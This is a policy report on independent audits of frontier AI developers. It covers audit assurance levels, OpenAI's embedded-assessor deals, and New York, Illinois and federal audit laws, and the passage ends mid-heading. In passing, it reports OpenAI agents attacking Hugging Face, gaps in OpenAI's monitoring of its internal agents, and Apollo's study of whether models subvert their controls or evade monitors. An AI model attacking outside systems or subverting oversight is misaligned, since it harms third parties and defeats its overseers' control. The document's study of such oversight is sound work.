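After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss an ability that appears only with skilled prompting, and would not find a model that the company had concealed. METR had roughly this level of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

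At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. It also asks staff how they really make decisions. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined fraud.

An AAL-3 auditor also looks for activity the developer has not disclosed, partly by checking how the developer used its computing power. If a developer has 100,000 chips and can explain 95 per cent of their use over 90 days, the unexplained 5 per cent is 450,000 chip-days. That is enough to run 10,000 chips for 45 days, which might be an undisclosed training run. Somebody other than the developer must fund an AAL-3 audit.

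At AAL-4, auditors assume the developer will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would inspect buildings and test samples of hardware for tampering, and employees could earn rewards for revealing hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the standard from arms control and think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought that with early investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very unsure about these dates and the costs. Some of them work for organisations that stand to gain from demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC.

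Publishing an audit's level would help customers tell a quick audit from a deep one, which they may otherwise be unable to do, as the first section's example showed. The level describes the auditor's access and effort, though, and a careless auditor can waste both. The estimates also suggest that fees are not the main obstacle to the lower levels. A frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford $600,000, but it may be much more reluctant to open its records.

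### Voluntary or compulsory

Brundage and colleagues expect customers, investors and insurers to create some demand for voluntary audits. They doubt it will be enough, because some developers will see an advantage in cutting corners, and customers have little influence over developers that do not make selling products a priority, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc.

They think a mandate could help if market pressure proves too weak, especially where harm falls on outsiders, but warn that it could burden developers without improving safety much. They recommend most firmly that governments require audits before buying AI, above all for health and defence. They also discuss either requiring or strongly encouraging audits of every developer above some threshold, but don't choose between the two. One difficulty is that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards to audit against. Whether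 or not audits are required, they want private auditors to do most of the work under public oversight.

### Kinds of access

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but the safeguards are on and the developer chooses which versions to release. Testers call this black-box access because they see only the model's inputs and outputs. If the model refuses to answer a dangerous question, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have answered without it. A developer can make black-box access more useful by supplying unreleased versions or versions without safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning.

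With grey-box access, the auditor can also see part of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An auditor with enough access can retrain a model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

Other questions are about the company, and an auditor can answer them from its records. Training logs can reveal models the developer never mentioned, and records of past tests can show whether it published only the favorable results. Minutes, incident reports and approval emails show who knew about a problem and what they did about it.

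Auditors also need to talk to staff, who know which documents matter and which rules people ignore. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people most, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

### What deeper access has shown

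Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does external evaluations, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. But the argument seems right, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company or during its training.

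METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, tried deeper access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators did not check the fixes.

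They also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. Testing through an API could not have produced that figure, because it describes how OpenAI set up its own systems. The width of the range suggests that even people working inside OpenAI could not measure the coverage precisely. The pilot was small, but in November OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to similar internal resources, according to the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

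### Why developers refuse, and what a contract can settle

Developers have some good reasons to refuse access, one of which is security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each extra person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Details of how a model might help someone make a weapon are dangerous in themselves.

A contract can reduce much of the risk that an audit will expose a developer's secrets. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators, who worked on OpenAI's devices and could not take them off the premises. A developer can also divide sensitive material among several auditors, so that none sees all of it. Newer software lets an auditor test a model without seeing the developer's secrets or revealing its own. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial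 use.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. Such terms are common enough in other industries, but they have a drawback here because there are few qualified auditors.

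The information a developer most wants to protect may also be what outsiders need to judge the risk. For example, how a company trained its model is a valuable secret, but it may also explain why the model cheats. A contract can send disputes over redactions to an independent arbitrator and let the auditor say how the missing material affects its conclusions, but only if the developer agrees to those terms.

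METR wrote its June report under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI checked only for confidential material and that the report's conclusions did not change. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

Of these reasons, legal exposure is the hardest to resolve by contract. Privacy law may forbid a developer to share people's data, and export controls may forbid it to show some technology to foreign nationals. A developer and its auditor cannot waive those laws themselves, so they need an exemption or a licence from the government, as they would to share classified knowledge about weapons.

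A developer may also fear that a written list of its faults will end up as evidence in a lawsuit. A confidentiality clause between the developer and the auditor will not usually stop a court from ordering them to hand over the document. Legislators could protect audit papers from such orders, but that would make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

A developer might sue its auditor if its share price falls after an honest but unfavourable report. The developer can promise in the contract not to sue, but that promise would not bind its shareholders. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest a carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

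Some developers will refuse access without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should then draw an adverse inference, as company auditors do when a client withholds records. That puts pressure on a developer that needs a clean report to win customers or get insurance. A developer that doesn't need one can end the contract or never sign it. Only a law can then make it open its records, let its staff answer questions, and pay a penalty for false answers.

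## OpenAI and Anthropic: outside evaluators invited by the developer

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies and check their safety practices, although no law required it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. The terms show how much access a frontier developer will grant voluntarily.

The industry calls these outsiders embedded evaluators or embedded assessors. They spend weeks or months at the company, using its equipment and some of its internal records. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments more narrowly, as evaluations that test claims about the safety of frontier models.

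### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried something similar that summer, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It asked METR to help work out what had happened. Two METR employees investigated with a third researcher, who was a contractor according to CNBC (2026) and came from another non-profit according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI first allowed them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI. The researchers published their report in late August.

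The three researchers had far more material than they could read. They acknowledged in the report that they had left much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, calls the result "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, since three people on site for six days can put in at most 18 working days. But the researchers admitted the weakness themselves, which helps readers who could not otherwise tell a hurried inquiry from a thorough one.

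The inquiry had several features of an audit, including outside investigators, non-public evidence and a public report. But OpenAI decided whether to hold it, whom to invite and how long the investigators could stay. OpenAI also had less to hide than in a routine audit, because the attack was already public. A yearly audit might uncover something that nobody outside the company knew.

The public learned less from METR and Redwood's other project that summer, a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions on their own.

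### Two pledges and a White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. Researchers had recently left his company and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. He wanted developers to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day.

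Anthropic then announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. They will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because, it said, the work is important and urgent. It thinks the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from government. It was also talking to METR and other non-profits, which planned to try out parts of the arrangement with their own money.

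A consultancy that Anthropic pays has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency. Accenture's size doesn't guarantee its independence, even though it could survive the loss of one client. Enron's auditor could have too, and it still approved misleading accounts.

On 29 September President Trump presented technology executives with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". They are also supposed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have an independent board committee oversee what the assessors find and how the company responds. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

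Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what would make them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them, but the objection is sound. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, ask it a narrow question, and use the favourable report to claim that it had met its commitment.

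### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| Assessor | Task | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
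| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run; transcripts; monitoring records | Findings, subject to redaction |
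| Transluce | Judge how good OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment are | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help to fix unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

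Alignment, in the third row, means that a model does what its developer intends.

Apollo will try to verify or falsify four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's first report will cover training and its second the other three claims.

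METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet set its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce and its staff accept no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access over about eight weeks.

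Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than an audit, and thezvi compares it to contract work. OpenAI would have reason to pay for help fixing its models even if nobody outside the company cared about audits. According to a news report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, but Goodfire declined.

### Who decides what the assessors see

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and it decides on every request for more access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo when sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but someone at OpenAI will often be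 the first to judge which reason applies.

Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

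Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor to save time. If Apollo finds the event in the logs, it can publish the finding, though OpenAI may redact some of the evidence. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not reveal what the engineer said.

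Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. The right is an improvement on the summer pilot, when evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own. Readers can now draw conclusions from OpenAI's refusals, much as Grossman's customers did from a seller's silence, but they may not know whether OpenAI was hiding a dangerous fault or an ordinary trade secret.

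Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it is not allowed to publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack began with an internal test, so this rule keeps from the public findings about a kind of danger that has already harmed an outsider.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. thezvi objected that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Amodei had given as a purpose of embedding outsiders. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

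EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned that OpenAI's limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Even if Apollo had seen only a few records, a single clear case of subversion would disprove the claim that models have never attempted it, but finding no case in those records would do much less to support that claim.

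### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

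The two accounts may describe the same conversations. An employee who helps an auditor has to discuss sensitive information, and the company can call this cooperation or a leak depending on what it had authorised. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, other employees now have more reason to keep quiet, because they know that people who worked with evaluators lost their jobs and they may not know what was allowed. A list of approved employees makes this clearer, but the company then knows who the auditor's sources are.

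Before he left, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for slightly better access. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised continued access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. When OpenAI published the November terms, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

### What donors can pay for

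METR can turn down developers' money because it has other supporters. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6m in 2024. METR is much better funded than it was, though the two figures are not quite comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

Suppose METR receives the $71m over three years, or about $24m a year, and a deep, continuous audit costs $5m a year for each developer, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their third assurance level. If METR spent the money only on auditing the largest developers, it could audit nearly five of them.

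Staff are harder to find. Apollo is sending six people to one developer for four months to study one kind of misbehaviour. Keeping a team of that size at five developers all year would take 30 people, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Auditors would need more teams to cover theft, misuse and management decisions. The developers, which have raised tens of billions of dollars, want to hire many of the same people.

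Donations may also stop, because a lower risk of disaster is a public good and each donor can leave others to pay for it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a large system of assessors. Private investors have also put money into the field. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40m funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. But its investors will eventually want revenue, and the obvious customers for audits of frontier developers are the developers themselves.

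An auditor that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. If OpenAI stopped cooperating with METR, METR could keep its donors but would struggle to do much of the work they pay for. The list of model evaluations alongside METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in partnership with their developers. It also includes DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without any company's involvement because anyone can download them. METR can't examine an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic unless the company agrees.

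### A shared fund, an industry body and accreditation

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay for assessments through a common fund, so that no developer pays its own assessor. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $50m for a company spending $100bn. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Five companies contributing $10m to $50m each would provide $50m to $250m a year.

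Their precedent is TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Like the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, these entrepreneurs were probably trying to prevent their own losses, whereas an AI developer would contribute mainly to prevent harm to other people.

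The fund would pay auditors centrally, as in Gujarat. But the Gujarat factories had to let their auditors in, whereas an AI developer could contribute to the fund and still refuse to open its records. It could also stop contributing and still benefit from the trust the fund's work had created. The fund could discourage this by assessing only its contributors, so customers could see which developers were missing. Koivula and Tlaie would also give assessors a protected way to report interference and penalise companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund could hardly impose a serious penalty on a company that was free to leave.

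In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers in the United States. Rubio-Licht relays a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. If one body tested every developer's models in the same way, customers could compare the results and no developer could choose an easier test. But the companies would be setting up the body that tests them, so they might agree on tests they could all pass.

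FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. An AI standards body without similar legal backing could expel a developer but couldn't stop it from releasing a model.

Elon Musk has suggested that developers in the United States and China test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them. Developers already worry that evaluators will leak their secrets to competitors.

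Desai wants accreditation for auditors to include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, clear methods and independent quality reviews. Some evaluators have begun to adopt their own standards. Transluce, for example, will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Such rules would help customers tell competent auditors from poor ones, but an accredited auditor would still see only what its contract allows.

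None of these proposals by itself requires a developer to fix what an auditor finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, and an obligation to fix deficiencies.

### What a developer loses by stopping

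A manufacturer that left Underwriters Laboratories lost its label, and a company that refused an audit could lose its chance to list on the New York Stock Exchange. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors come with no comparable certificate. If OpenAI ended them, it would lose some useful advice and would probably face bad publicity, especially if the assessors explained what had happened.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last only four months and six weeks, respectively, so OpenAI may never have to break one. It can decline to renew them or offer less next time. It has already promised employee-like access and delivered less, and the most visible consequence so far has been criticism.

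OpenAI was under unusually strong pressure in November. California sued the company that same week, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. A developer that agrees to audits under such pressure may lose interest once news coverage declines.

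Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has some influence over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has doubts about OpenAI's oversight, reports that committee member Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. The committee could therefore take a bad report seriously, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and an assessor can't make it act.

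OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to use outside evaluators. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. Such a requirement would benefit OpenAI commercially, since its rivals would also have to pay for audits and open their records.

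## Compulsory audits by private auditors: New York City and Illinois

Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to have some automated hiring tools audited by private firms. In 2026 Illinois adopted an audit requirement for frontier AI developers, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national one. Only the New York law has a track record so far. Few employers have published an audit under it, probably in large part because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

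### What a bias audit measures

Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and then compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and passes 100, a selection rate of 25 per cent. It screens 300 women and passes 60, a rate of 20 per cent. The women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 once it has published the figure. A rejected candidate could, however, cite that figure in a discrimination claim.

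Two auditors should get the same ratio from the same data, but they may use different data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law allows an audit to leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as somebody discloses the choice. Suppose the tool in the example passed 22 of 150 women in the first half of the year and 38 of 150 in the second, and a quarter of the men in both halves. The women's ratio was 0.59 in the first half, but an audit of the second half alone would report no ratio below 0.98.

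The employer hires the auditor or relies on an audit that the tool's vendor has arranged. The auditor must have had no part in developing or using the tool and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but its fee still comes from a company that wants a good result. The rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

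Some of the problems are in the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the data's reliability and the range of groups it includes among the law's difficulties. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that has built software to help employers comply. If many candidates never stated their race, an auditor can calculate the ratio correctly and still learn little about how the tool treats those candidates.

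### Who decides that the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the 373 employers without a published audit were breaking the law.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

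Two employers could therefore buy the same scoring tool and have different duties. One interviews the 50 candidates with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other tells its recruiters to treat the score as one consideration among several, and concludes that it doesn't need an audit. Its recruiters may follow the score almost every time, but nobody outside the company can see that, and the company does not have to explain its conclusion to the city.

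Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, because a missing audit does not show that an employer has broken the law. Job candidates also cannot assume the worst about a silent employer, as Grossman's customers could about a seller they knew had a box of apples, because candidates do not know whether the employer uses a hiring tool at all.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with lower ratios also had a reason to decide the law did not cover them.

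In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical review of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

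Complaints were unlikely to reveal many violations, because a candidate who has seen no notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected them. After a first violation, fines can reach $1,500 for each day of unlawful use, or more than $500,000 over a year, but an employer that expects nobody to check can ignore them.

The polluting factories in Gujarat at least bought cheap audits, because the regulator knew which factories had to file a report and could cut off their electricity. New York had no list of the employers its mandate covered, and those employers often did not get even a quick audit.

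### Illinois audits a developer's own framework

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. It requires audits of frontier developers that earned more than $500m in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. California and New York State have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

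Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. The framework must address risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the developer's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The yearly audit covers compliance with the Act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work.

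The developer still writes the framework. One developer might promise to test every new model for bioweapon risk with its safeguards removed, while another promises only to consider such tests. Both could pass the audit unless the auditor decides the second promise is too vague to satisfy the Act. If both passed, readers would know that both had kept their promises, but not that one had promised much more.

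The Act has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. For example, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Lawmakers clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of trade secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic, the emergency agency and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

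The Act also requires large developers to let employees report problems anonymously within the company and to update those who do every month on what has happened. Employees can also call a state hotline. These channels may prove as useful as the audit, given that OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked with outside evaluators.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. According to Carahsoft, the maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. If skipping an audit counts as a single violation, a developer could skip the first year's audit and pay at most $1m. That is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the law applies, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost. The penalty is large enough to make a cheap audit worth buying, but a developer with something serious to hide might still pay it rather than open its records.

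### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two separate outside checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties would grow with the company's size over the previous three years.

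| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of spending on AI development | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of spending on AI development |
| Main question | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's handling of risk good enough? |
| Who does it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
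| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the government at the same time |

The IVO assesses more than whether the developer keeps its own promises. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1bn of property.

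That definition could let a developer skip worthwhile precautions. Suppose a model brings $200bn of benefits a year and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500bn of harm, an expected loss of $5bn. A $1bn precaution would halve the chance and save $2.5bn on average, as in the insurance example. But the benefits are 40 times the expected loss even without the precaution, so an IVO could call the mitigation acceptable without it. A better test would be whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

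After an IVO delivers its report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven more to judge whether that is enough. Thirty days after receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send the government a summary with the IVO's opinion. The bill requires officials to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but does not itself oblige the developer to follow the recommendations.

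If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict work on the model. OpenAI's voluntary assessors have no comparable route to an official who can stop the work.

### Access and the auditor's incentives

Both kinds of auditor would have a right to access the records, systems and staff they reasonably need, whereas OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may interview. But for compliance audits, the developer could insist that auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. An auditor that has to remember thousands of log entries may struggle to show later how it reached its conclusion. The bill is stricter about IVO assessments, requiring security rules to be narrowly tailored and the report to describe any serious limit on access.

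Developers would still choose their auditors. The bill would bar compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, but it would not cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client or require developers to change auditors. Officials would write the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest, and could include such limits in them.

An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. This is the closest thing in any of these laws to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Without it, the government might not discover a careless assessment until after a disaster. But the bill doesn't require a minimum number of repeats,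 so an underfunded office might order very few.

The bill limits lawsuits against auditors, which are another way to keep them careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury that results from wilful misconduct. Someone whose business burned down because an IVO was careless could not sue it. Immunity would probably attract more firms to the work, since few could survive a claim for a billion-dollar accident. The immunity covers the auditor but not the developer, unlike the shield in the first version of California's SB 813.

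### Supporters and prospects

Supporters disagree about how much the bill still needs to change. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*). Fathom and the research institute AVERI, which Miles Brundage leads, also praised it, but AVERI wanted clearer audit provisions. For example, one clause entitles officials to a redacted compliance report, while another requires developers to send them an unredacted copy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives the bill qualified support.

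Much of the argument concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as one of the bill's targets. According to the office's *ICYMI*, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed a broader version in June but backed the July bill.

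The bill's preemption of state laws would take effect on enactment, but the first compliance audits would be due a year later, and IVO assessments later still. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2027, it could have preempted Illinois's audit requirement just before the first audits began, with no federal audit due until the end of 2028. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

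In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws and letting stronger ones stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of the month that she had not released the full text. Her revision would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

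LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Ted Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

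### Why require audits

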